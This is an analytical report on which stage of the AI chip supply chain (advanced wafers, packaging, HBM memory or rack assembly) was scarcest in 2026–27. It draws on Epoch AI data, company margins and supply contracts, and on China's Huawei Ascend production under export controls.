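Labour is a weaker point in Patel's case. His interviewer noted that a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people at its peak. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take over 400,000 workers, in a country with around 800,000 electricians. Patel agreed that labour was a "humongous constraint" and expected factories in Asia to build larger sections of data centres in advance. Amazon already has this problem and is paying to house workers in West Texas for the two or three years its project there will take. Its infrastructure chief promised in 2023 that its capacity shortage would end before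 2027, but Amazon now expects demand to exceed capacity in 2027 too.

Patel's argument is convincing about generators, which many firms can make in many ways, and it suggests that power will stop being the main limit before EUV scanners do. But racks could still sit unused for another year or two for lack of buildings. During that time, customers short of power have another reason to compete for N3 wafers, because newer chips are more efficient. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that Vera Rubin produces about ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model handles) per megawatt as Grace Blackwell, though the true gain may be much smaller.

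## Which stage do quantities and prices show to be the scarcest?

Almost every supplier in the chain, from memory makers to Foxconn, said it was fully booked in 2026, but they can't all have been the bottleneck. Converting wafers, packages, memory and racks into accelerators per year shows how close their capacities are. Prices and contracts are a second test, because buyers should pay the most to end their costliest shortage.

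### How Epoch AI measured the inputs

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* dataset estimates how much of the world's advanced logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM went into accelerators designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

Epoch AI estimates how many wafers and how much packaging and memory went into accelerators from the number sold. It adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold, such as the 600,000 to 700,000 H20 GPUs that export controls kept out of China. It assigns about 77% of the logic wafers for a quarter's sales, and two-thirds of the packaging and memory, to the quarter before the sale.

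Epoch AI estimates the world supply of each input differently. For logic wafers, it divides TSMC's wafer revenue by an estimated price, about $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer, and assumes TSMC has 90% of world capacity. For packaging, it draws a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates. It measures HBM supply in dollars by dividing one maker's HBM revenue by that maker's market share.

| Input | Share used by the four designers in 2025 | Plausible range |
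|---|---|---|
| HBM | 90% | 80–100% |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 81–94% |
| Logic wafers, 3 to 5 nanometres | 10% | 8–12% |

The ranges are rough calculations from Epoch AI's figures. For HBM, Epoch AI finds a 5% chance that its estimate of the four designers' use exceeds world supply, though actual use cannot. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the designers' share is between 80% and 100% with 90% confidence. The packaging range uses the lowest and highest capacity estimates, and the logic range uses the extremes for wafer prices and TSMC's share. Both of these ranges are too narrow because they leave out errors in the number of chips and in yields.

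Outside estimates mostly agree. By TrendForce's estimates, the same four designers together account for 95% of HBM. Using JP Morgan's higher figure for Google's chips would raise the packaging share to about 89%. SemiAnalysis counts 7% fewer N3 wafers in 2025 than Epoch AI does.

HBM and CoWoS have few uses outside AI, so AI would take most of them even if they were plentiful, and the shares in the table therefore don't rank the stages by scarcity. A low share of logic wafers means that AI companies could still get more by outbidding other users. In 2025, Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than the four designers combined. In 2026, AI was due to take nearly 60% of N3 output, which left much less for AI companies to win from other users.

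Changes over time reveal more about packaging and memory:

| Quarter | Packaging | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging was almost fully used in the winter of 2024–25 and then eased as TSMC added lines, while memory tightened. There are three reasons to treat these figures with caution. Chinese companies were stockpiling memory in late 2024 ahead of an American export ban, so the third of HBM that didn't go to the four designers wasn't necessarily spare. The 97% for late 2025 may be too high, since it includes unfinished chips that Nvidia held on 26 January 2026. And the packaging average covers two variants whose supply differed in mid-2025, when stocks built up for the older CoWoS-S while Blackwell's CoWoS-L stayed tight.

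Nvidia's stock of raw materials, worth $3.8 billion in January 2026, supports the view that the bottleneck has shifted towards memory. Epoch AI assumes that GPUs account for 70–80% of Nvidia's inventory and that HBM makes up 30–70% of the GPU materials. On those assumptions, Nvidia held $0.8–2.1 billion of HBM, enough for one to three weeks at its rate of use at the time. If packaging had been much scarcer than memory, Nvidia should have had more HBM waiting to be packaged.

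### How many GPUs does a wafer give?

The dataset ends before most accelerators moved to N3 and leaves out racks, so a comparison for 2026 needs other figures. A convenient unit for it is one Rubin GPU plus its share of the rack's CPUs and switches.

A gigawatt powers about 5,260 racks at 190 kilowatts each, or 379,000 GPUs. Dylan Patel estimates that a gigawatt takes 55,000 N3 wafers, which works out to 6.9 GPUs per wafer, close to the 6.4 implied by the phone example. Nvidia said in August that a 4.25-gigawatt campus for OpenAI could hold about 1.5 million GPUs. That is 353,000 per gigawatt, which with Patel's estimate also gives 6.4 per wafer.

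Patel runs SemiAnalysis, which also produced the phone example, so the two wafer figures probably come from the same model, and their agreement adds little support. Nvidia's figure is independent, but it supports only the number of GPUs per gigawatt.

The calculation also assumes that GPU racks use all the power, with none going to cooling, storage or separate network racks, which may be why Nvidia's count is lower. If each rack draws 220 kilowatts, the result falls to 6.0 GPUs per wafer. The earlier estimate from die sizes and yields was about 14 GPUs per wafer, and nothing in the power calculation explains that gap.

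### Four stages in one unit

At 6.9 GPUs per wafer, the 1.1 million N3 wafers due to go to AI in 2026 are enough for 7.6 million GPUs.

TSMC's packaging capacity should average about 85,000 wafers a month in 2026, halfway between the estimates for the end of 2025 and the end of 2026. With 12 packages per wafer and a 95% yield, that is enough for about 11.6 million packages over the year.

Chiam and colleagues say that 27,690 million gigabits is nearly 80% of the year's demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so total demand is about 4.3 billion gigabytes. If memory makers can meet that demand in full, there is enough HBM for 14.3 million GPUs, at 288 gigabytes per GPU and with 5% lost in packaging.

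Rack assembly capacity is the hardest to estimate. Foxconn said in late 2025 that it could build nearly 1,000 AI racks a week, and it wants half the market, so it presumably has less than half now. That suggests all server makers together can build at least 2,000 a week. Nvidia's sales imply a similar figure. In the quarter to October 2026, its data centre revenue without Vera Rubin was $87.6 billion. At $25 billion per gigawatt and 130 kilowatts per rack, that is about 27,000 racks' worth of GPUs, or 2,100 a week, although some of the GPUs went into smaller servers. Two thousand racks a week would hold 7.5 million GPUs a year, or 15 million if server makers doubled their capacity during 2026.

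| Stage | GPUs in 2026 | GPUs in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers for AI | 7.6 million | 14.5 million |
| Packaging | 11.6 million | 17.8 million |
| HBM | 14.3 million | no good estimate |
| Rack assembly | 7.5–15 million | 15 million or more |

N3 wafers look like the tightest input in 2026, apart from the very low estimate for racks. But the table assumes every accelerator is a Rubin. Blackwell and other chips on older processes use packaging, memory and racks without using any N3 wafers for their own dies, so their needs must be subtracted from those three rows.

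Nvidia took 58.5% of packaging in 2025. If its share is the same in 2026 and about three-quarters of its GPUs are Blackwells, Blackwell alone will take 44%. The three-quarters figure is a guess based on Vera Rubin's small share of sales in its first quarter. Setting aside 45% for older chips leaves enough packaging for 6.4 million Rubins, enough HBM for 7.9 million, and enough rack assembly for 4 to 8 million. Packaging then becomes tighter than N3 wafers, which happens whenever older chips take more than about a third of packaging.

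### How fragile is the ranking?

The table below starts from the corrected figures and changes one or two assumptions at a time. All figures are in millions of GPUs for 2026.

| Change | N3 wafers | Packaging | HBM | Tightest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 6.4 | 7.9 | Packaging |
| Older chips take 30%, not 45% | 7.6 | 8.1 | 10.0 | N3 wafers |
| 6 GPUs per N3 wafer, and the highest packaging estimate | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.9 | N3 wafers |
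| 14 GPUs per N3 wafer | 15.4 | 6.4 | 7.9 | Packaging |
| HBM supply a quarter below demand | 7.6 | 6.4 | 5.9 | HBM |

Rack assembly, chip packaging and advanced wafer fabrication could each be the scarcest stage under some plausible assumption. Rack assembly would be the scarcest if server makers had added no capacity since late 2025, which is unlikely given how quickly Foxconn had expanded until then.

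Epoch AI's data also allow a comparison of wafers with packaging that doesn't depend on the disputed number of GPUs per wafer. In 2025 the four designers used about 380,000 logic wafers and 560,000 packaging wafers, or 0.68 logic wafers for each packaging wafer. At that ratio, all of TSMC's packaging capacity in 2026 could use only about 700,000 logic wafers. AI was due to get 1.1 million N3 wafers, plus the wafers for Blackwell. Even if a third of the N3 wafers went to CPUs and network chips, the rest would use all the packaging capacity, leaving none for Blackwell.

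That points to packaging as the limit, unless N3 wafers yield far fewer good accelerator dies than 5-nanometre wafers did. The 6.9 figure implies that either they do or the rest of the system takes much more N3 silicon than anyone has described. Without TSMC's yields, the public data can't show whether wafers or packaging is scarcer in 2026, but they rule out a gap between the two as wide as in early 2024, when packaging was clearly the limit.

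The 2027 forecasts don't show clearly which stage is scarcer either. The supply of N3 wafers for AI is forecast to nearly double, while packaging capacity grows by about half. If older chips take only 15% of packaging capacity that year, the rest is enough to package 15.1 million Rubins, while the N3 wafers are enough to make 14.5 million.

Memory could easily fall behind both. Putting 288 gigabytes in each of 14.5 million GPUs would take 4.4 billion gigabytes, slightly more than all HBM demand in 2026. If a quarter of those GPUs were Rubin Ultras with four times the memory, the total would be 7.7 billion gigabytes. Larger GPUs probably need more logic silicon too, so TSMC would make fewer of them, but HBM output would still have to grow very quickly.

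### What profit margins reveal

When a part is scarce, its maker can charge more without spending more to produce it. That should raise its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. These are rounded figures from the companies' annual accounts, with Vertiv standing in for the cooling suppliers, although it also sells power equipment:

| Company | Stage | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
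| Foxconn | Rack assembly | 6% | 6% |
| Vertiv | Cooling and power equipment | 35% | 36% |
| ASML | Lithography scanners | 51% | 53% |
| TSMC | Logic wafers and packaging | 54% | 60% |
| SK Hynix | Memory | −2% | 60% |

The level of a company's margin is a poor guide to scarcity, because a company with no serious competitor can have high margins whether or not its product is in short supply. Nvidia reported a margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, higher than any in the table, yet it owns no chip factories. ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners and still earns a lower margin than TSMC. Margins also differ between industries in normal times, because chipmakers need a larger gross profit than assemblers to pay for research.

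Changes in margin avoid much of this problem, since a company that was powerful in both years should show little change. Foxconn's margin stayed flat while demand for AI racks rose sharply, which is evidence against a shortage of assembly. The margin is an imperfect measure, because a server maker's revenue can include the GPUs that pass through its factory, which makes its own contribution look small. Even so, if a server maker adds a $200,000 fee to $3.3 million of parts, its margin is about 6%, and doubling the fee would raise it to 11%. Foxconn also makes phones and other electronics, which would dilute the rise, but a large increase in assembly prices should still have been visible in its margin by 2025.

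TSMC's margin rose by six points, but it had also been about 60% in 2022, before the AI boom. The increase may therefore reflect fuller factories after a slump as much as scarce wafers.

Memory shows by far the largest change, but some of it is recovery from losses in 2023, so a later starting point is fairer. SK Hynix's operating profit rose from about 11.4 trillion won in the third quarter of 2025, already a record, to 83.3 trillion won a year later. Memory makers opened few new fabs in that time, so higher prices must account for most of this sevenfold rise.

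Nvidia's accounts show the same thing from the buyer's side. In August its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said prices had risen more than Nvidia expected. She forecast that the gross margin would fall from 75% to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027, which means costs per dollar of sales would rise from 25 cents to about 28.5, an increase of 14%. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used $24.3 billion of HBM in 2025, roughly two-fifths of what its products cost to make. If that proportion still holds, memory prices would have to rise by about 35% to raise total costs by 14% alone.

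NVIDIA's margin in the October quarter was slightly above its 74% forecast, so the costs may be coming later than it expected. The company also plans to pass some of them on through price increases early in 2027. Kress blamed memory for the lower margin, not wafers, packaging or assembly.

### Why a cheap wafer can still be scarce

A wafer shortage would barely raise Nvidia's costs if TSMC chose not to raise its prices. In June, TSMC CEO C.C. Wei told shareholders that the company would need a long time to meet demand but would keep prices stable (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'*).

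The price of a wafer could be far below what it is worth to its buyer. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin uses 55,000 N3 wafers and brings Nvidia about $40 billion, so each wafer supports roughly $730,000 of revenue. TSMC charges about $20,000 per wafer. If wafers were the only thing limiting Nvidia's sales, it would pay many times the current price for another.

The same argument applies to any essential part, even a $50 coupling with only one supplier, so it doesn't prove that wafers are the bottleneck. But it does mean that TSMC's modest prices aren't evidence that wafers are plentiful. Because TSMC keeps its prices stable, it has to ration wafers, and the shortage appears as unfilled orders. TSMC probably accepts lower profits to keep its customers' trust and give them less reason to try Samsung or Intel.

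TSMC may not have fully restrained its prices. TechNode, reporting on tight 3-nanometre capacity, expected prices to rise 15%, and in October TSMC was reportedly considering increases of up to 20% for CoWoS packaging. If both reports are right, TSMC is raising wafer and packaging prices by similar amounts, so the increases don't show which is scarcer. Memory prices rose much further, but memory makers don't share TSMC's pricing policy, so comparing their price increases with TSMC's exaggerates how much scarcer memory is.

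### Who pays in advance, and for how long?

Long contracts and deposits can be signs of a shortage that doesn't show up in prices. A customer that commits now to buy in 2028 risks losing money, so it usually won't commit if it expects supply to be plentiful by then.

KSL quotes ASML's Roger Dassen saying that the down payments on its scanners are "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. The payments make ASML's order book more believable than a list of customers' wishes, but they may not stop all over-ordering. At Patel's speed, one scanner can print about 30,000 N3 wafers a year, which TSMC sells for about $600 million. With that much revenue at stake, a customer might risk losing the deposit on a $200 million machine to avoid having too few.

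ASML also plans to raise prices in 2027 and 2028. It could probably get customers to commit further ahead, but it isn't yet accepting orders for 2029 and 2030. Dassen said ASML doesn't want to sell everything to the first few customers and then have to turn another away. ASML's contract lengths, like TSMC's prices, therefore understate the shortage.

Investors seem less sure that the scanner shortage will last. Han Dieperink, whose firm Aureus owns ASML shares, said that "ASML itself is now the bottleneck". Yet ASML's share price fell from more than 45 times expected earnings in June to about 30 times in October. A Jefferies analyst attributed the fall mainly to doubts about the high expectations for 2028 and 2029. Those doubts concern future demand for scanners and are compatible with a severe shortage in 2027.

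Nvidia has made the largest commitments. Its supply commitments reached $279 billion in August, mostly for long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to 정's (2026) *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*. They stood at $390 billion by November, according to Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

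Nvidia is growing so fast that its commitments would rise even if its contracts stayed the same length. Dividing them by the cost of the goods it sells removes that effect:

| | July quarter | October quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Supply commitments | $279 billion | $390 billion |
| Cost of goods sold in the quarter | about $24 billion | about $29 billion |
| Commitments would last | about 35 months | about 40 months |

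The commitments therefore grew faster than the business, which suggests that Nvidia now expects shortages to last longer than it expected in the summer. Higher memory prices inflate the later figure somewhat, and if Nvidia grows by 75% next year, it will use up the supplies in much less than 40 months. Kerravala reports that the agreements run through the end of the decade, while Kress said in August that the largest amounts fall in the first three years.

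The large share for memory fits the evidence from margins, but scarcity isn't the only possible reason. Memory is expensive, so a contract for it is large even when supply is normal. Memory makers also want a guaranteed buyer before they build, because they lost money in 2023. A long contract can therefore reflect the supplier's fear of an empty factory as well as the customer's need for the product.

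Some of Nvidia's newer commitments are for later steps. On 17 November it announced agreements covering substrates, packaging and assembly. Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, will expand its dedicated capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production is due to begin in the second half of 2027, but the full increase isn't due until the third quarter of 2028. Amkor and SPIL will add packaging capacity, and Foxconn will support Nvidia's next GPU and networking products.

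The Kinsus contract suggests that substrate supply, like that of wafers and scanners, can take years to expand. A substrate costs far less than the silicon on top of it, but Nvidia has to wait almost two years for the extra supply, about as long as for a quickly built fab. Foxconn's bookings through 2028 are weaker evidence of a shortage, because its margin had not risen by 2025.

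## What does China show about building racks without enough advanced wafers?

China has large electronics assembly and cooling industries, but its chipmakers can't buy EUV scanners, and the United States restricts the country's access to advanced accelerators and HBM. China is therefore a partial natural experiment in which parts of AI compute are hardest to supply. If racks are the hardest part, Chinese companies should do fairly well at supplying AI compute. If wafers and memory are harder, those companies should be able to build more racks than they can fill with chips.

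### One machine from 384 weaker chips

Huawei designs the Ascend, China's leading accelerator. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, admits that a single Ascend lags Nvidia's chips but says linking many Ascends makes the system competitive, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (2026). Huawei aims to meet demand with such systems, using the manufacturing processes "practically available to the Chinese mainland".

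The first large Chinese system was CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C accelerators. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes its 16 racks, of which 12 hold 32 accelerators each and four hold switches. All the accelerators can send data at full speed at once, and bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server.

Copper cables can't carry such fast signals across 16 racks, so Huawei used optical links. Patel, Nishball and Xie count 6,912 transceivers in each system (*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, 2025). Nvidia announced an optical system of 256 GPUs in 2022 but never mass-produced it, because the transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

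| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 384 |
| Processor dies | 144 | 768 |
| Racks | 1 | 16 |
| Speed at 16-bit precision | about 180 petaflops | 300 petaflops |
| Memory capacity | 1 | 3.6 times as much |
| Memory bandwidth | 1 | 2.1 times as much |
| Power | 120–140 kW | 4.1 times as much, or 490–570 kW |

Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's NVL72. For the same speed, it uses 3.2 times as many dies, 2.5 times as much electricity and nearly ten times as many racks. A company short of rack capacity would be unlikely to choose this design. Huawei's racks are also easier to build, since each draws 31 to 36 kilowatts on average, about a quarter of an NVL72's power.

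The electricity matters less in China than it would in America. Patel and colleagues say that since about 2011 China has added generating capacity equal to that of the whole American grid. They conclude that silicon, not power, limits China's AI industry.

Linking chips makes one machine more powerful, but it doesn't add to the total compute of the chips Huawei has or replace the ones it couldn't make. A fast network mainly reduces the time chips spend waiting for data, which is valuable when a model is too big for a few of them.

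### The systems of 2026

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. It fills about 160 cabinets and covers nearly 1,000 square metres, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026). A smaller version, which Huawei planned to show in October, has 1,024 chips in 16 compute cabinets. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) gives the smaller version's speed as 2 exaflops (2,000 petaflops) at 4-bit precision, a coarse number format that suits AI work.

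One Vera Rubin rack is faster than that. Epoch AI puts a Rubin GPU at 35 petaflops at 4-bit precision, so the rack's 72 GPUs reach 2.5 exaflops. Matching them would take about 1,300 Ascend 950s. Each Ascend 950 has roughly half the die area of a Rubin GPU, so Huawei would need about nine times as much processor silicon as Nvidia. The same ratio for CloudMatrix against the GB200 was under three. It rose partly because the comparison switched to 4-bit precision, at which Nvidia's newest chips are especially fast.

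The larger network may also be slower than advertised between distant chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the full system, and distant chips have to share links. The advertised speed is how fast each chip can send data into the network, not how fast that data can reach a chip at the other end. Software therefore has to keep heavy traffic between neighbouring chips.

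In September 2026, Huawei launched the Atlas 960E, which matches the Atlas 950's top speed with half as many chips (Huawei, 2026). It uses 5,500 optical units in place of the 48,000 plug-in modules Huawei says it would otherwise need. This saves over 550 kilowatts, about as much power as a CloudMatrix 384 draws.

Huawei has also built its older system in quantity. It had shipped over 300 of the 384-chip systems by September 2025 (Huawei, 2025). A year later it had deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If they are all full-sized, the roughly 700 extra systems took about 11,200 racks, or 215 a week. Foxconn alone planned to build 385 GB200 racks a week in 2025, and Huawei's racks each hold far less compute than those.

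Other Chinese companies can build them too. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that almost every major computing vendor at Shanghai's AI conference in July showed a system of this kind. This suggests that the necessary engineering is widespread, though an exhibit doesn't prove that a company can deliver in volume. Accelerators, however, are in short supply. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply couldn't keep up with demand.

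### How many Ascends can Huawei make?

Huawei doesn't publish its output, so analysts estimate it from the dies and memory it can get. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate 805,000 Ascends for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. They reject a reported figure of 200,000 as far too low.

Their estimate starts with 2.9 million dies that TSMC made for Huawei in breach of export controls. Huawei ordered them through another company, Sophgo. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes the rest without EUV. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. They say Ascend chips need at most 20,000 of them.

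A rough calculation supports this even if SMIC's yield is very poor. Epoch AI uses the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, only 18% of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work (0.7^(665 ÷ 137)). A wafer has room for about 80 dies, so about 14 would work. At 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC could make 3.4 million working dies a year, enough for 1.7 million 910Cs.

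Memory is much tighter. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024, including 7 million that Samsung delivered in the final month. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce only 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators. They thought Huawei could have made over 5 million accelerators with unlimited HBM.

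Epoch AI also finds HBM to be the main limit but estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026:

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth DRAM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from stockpiles and 2025 smuggling | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

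The 950PR accounts for most of the disagreement between the two estimates. Patel and colleagues had dismissed accelerators without HBM as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei, however, uses the 950PR, which has no HBM, to process users' prompts. This step needs a lot of computation but less memory bandwidth than generating the answer, so Huawei saves HBM for the chips that do that. The two estimates are close on how many accelerators Chinese HBM can support.

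Epoch AI's total may still be too high. The 950DT is expected to ship in volume only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and capacity is holding it back more than demand is, according to an analyst note reported on 30 November in CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026). If all 320,000 slip into 2027, the total for 2026 falls to about 1.2 million.

Estimates of the 910C alone differ more. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to double its 910C output to about 600,000 in 2026. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of what Patel and colleagues estimated.

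All these figures overstate Huawei's computing power, because its chips are slower than Nvidia's. Epoch AI counts the 1.5 million Ascends as equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. By the same measure, Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much compute. Software widens the gap. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Ascends, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

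### Is memory really the limit?

The two estimates aren't independent. Epoch AI uses wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work, and its forecasts to 2028 assume that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) runs short before logic or packaging. The evidence that memory is scarcer than logic therefore comes mainly from one firm.

Reported prices support it, though. In *HBM smuggling*, Stan (2026) relays The Information's account of how Samsung and SK Hynix memory reaches China. Packaging firms attach the memory to processors too weak for data centres, because the export rules apply to a package based on its processor. Workshops in China then melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many memory stacks crack or warp in the process. A broker in Shenzhen said that the price of a unit of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, had risen from several hundred dollars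 to about $4,000 in a year.

If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000 at that price, while Epoch AI guesses that the whole accelerator sells for about $20,000. The price comes from one anonymous dealer, and nobody knows how much memory arrives this way. But Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find their own HBM, which suggests it doesn't have enough.

Patel and colleagues report that Chinese negotiators also asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but not its controls on lithography or on orders from TSMC. The negotiators may have asked only for what they thought they could get.

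China's shortage of HBM is better evidence that advanced memory is hard to make than that memory wafers are scarce. CXMT expected to reach 300,000 memory wafers a month by the end of 2025, but by Epoch AI's figures it was using only 5,000 of them for HBM. It lacked the equipment to convert its lines to HBM, and its yields were low. The extra steps HBM needs resemble packaging more than ordinary wafer fabrication.

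Huawei is working on its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In February 2027 it will present a design with twice as many data connections as HBM4, according to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026). The design doesn't show how many memory stacks Chinese factories can make, and The Information reports that Huawei's next flagship accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, will still rely largely on Korean memory.

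### Finer chips without EUV

Without EUV, SMIC has to split its finest patterns into several DUV exposures, which must all line up. In April 2025, TrendForce relayed a Taiwanese report that this probably lowers the yield and efficiency of N+3, SMIC's most advanced process. Epoch AI gives N+3 a density of 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin.

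Huawei has adapted to the poor yield by making its dies smaller. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C has two of 665. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's phone example, about 35% of the smaller dies would work, compared with 18% of the larger ones, and a wafer would produce about 50 good dies instead of 14.

Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade. SMIC's next process should raise density by only 20%, yet Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028. Other changes would therefore have to raise performance by a factor of 3.3. Most of that would have to come from putting more silicon in each package, which uses more wafers and makes packaging harder.

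Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. It started with a phone chip in 2026 and plans to use the method in an Ascend chip in 2030. Stacking is much easier with small dies because each one is less likely to have a defect. Unless Huawei can find the bad dies before stacking them, about half of two-die stacks would work if the small dies had a 70% yield (0.7²). At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre die has a 12% yield, so only about 1% of stacks would work (0.12²).

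China can still import many of the machines that bond such layers, so this route avoids some export controls. Chinese researchers have also proposed a way to get below 3 nanometres with DUV alone, according to DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026). The proposal is a research plan and adds nothing to current output.

### Cooling parts for foreign racks

Chinese companies are in a stronger position in cooling. Zhou describes them breaking into the concentrated market for cold plates, coolant distribution units and couplings, which account for 85% of the cost of a liquid-cooling system. They can also practise at home, where a data centre with servers immersed in coolant opened in Guiyang in August. Its operator says cooling takes 0.15 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt-hour of computing, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 with air cooling.

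China is thus starting to supply parts for other countries' racks while its own accelerator makers depend partly on smuggled memory. If shortages of cooling parts slow Nvidia's suppliers, they can look for new sources in China, though testing and approval would take months. They have no similar way to get more N3 wafers or HBM.

### What the export controls can prove

Some of this result was inevitable, because the United States chose to restrict chips, HBM and the machines that make them. China has not been cut off from couplings, connectors or circuit boards, so its experience doesn't show how long it would take to replace those.

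The persistence of the HBM shortage is more informative. Two years after the HBM controls, and with strong state support, Chinese manufacturers still can't make enough. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte to grow from 2.7 times to 9 times, so the main constraint would shift from memory towards the performance of Huawei's chips. But Epoch AI's model doesn't include racks, so it couldn't have identified them as the limit.

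Huawei's systems are also only a partial test of rack building. CloudMatrix avoids the density that made the GB200 difficult to build. Patel and colleagues also believe that TSMC made CloudMatrix's switch chips, and that Huawei ordered them through shell companies. If they are right, even China's racks depend on foreign wafers.

The Chinese case is also weak evidence about delays like the GB200's. When accelerators are scarce, a server maker has time to fix leaks and bad connections before the next batch arrives, so a three-month rack problem may hold up almost no chips. It would hold up far more at a company with a warehouse full of finished GPUs.
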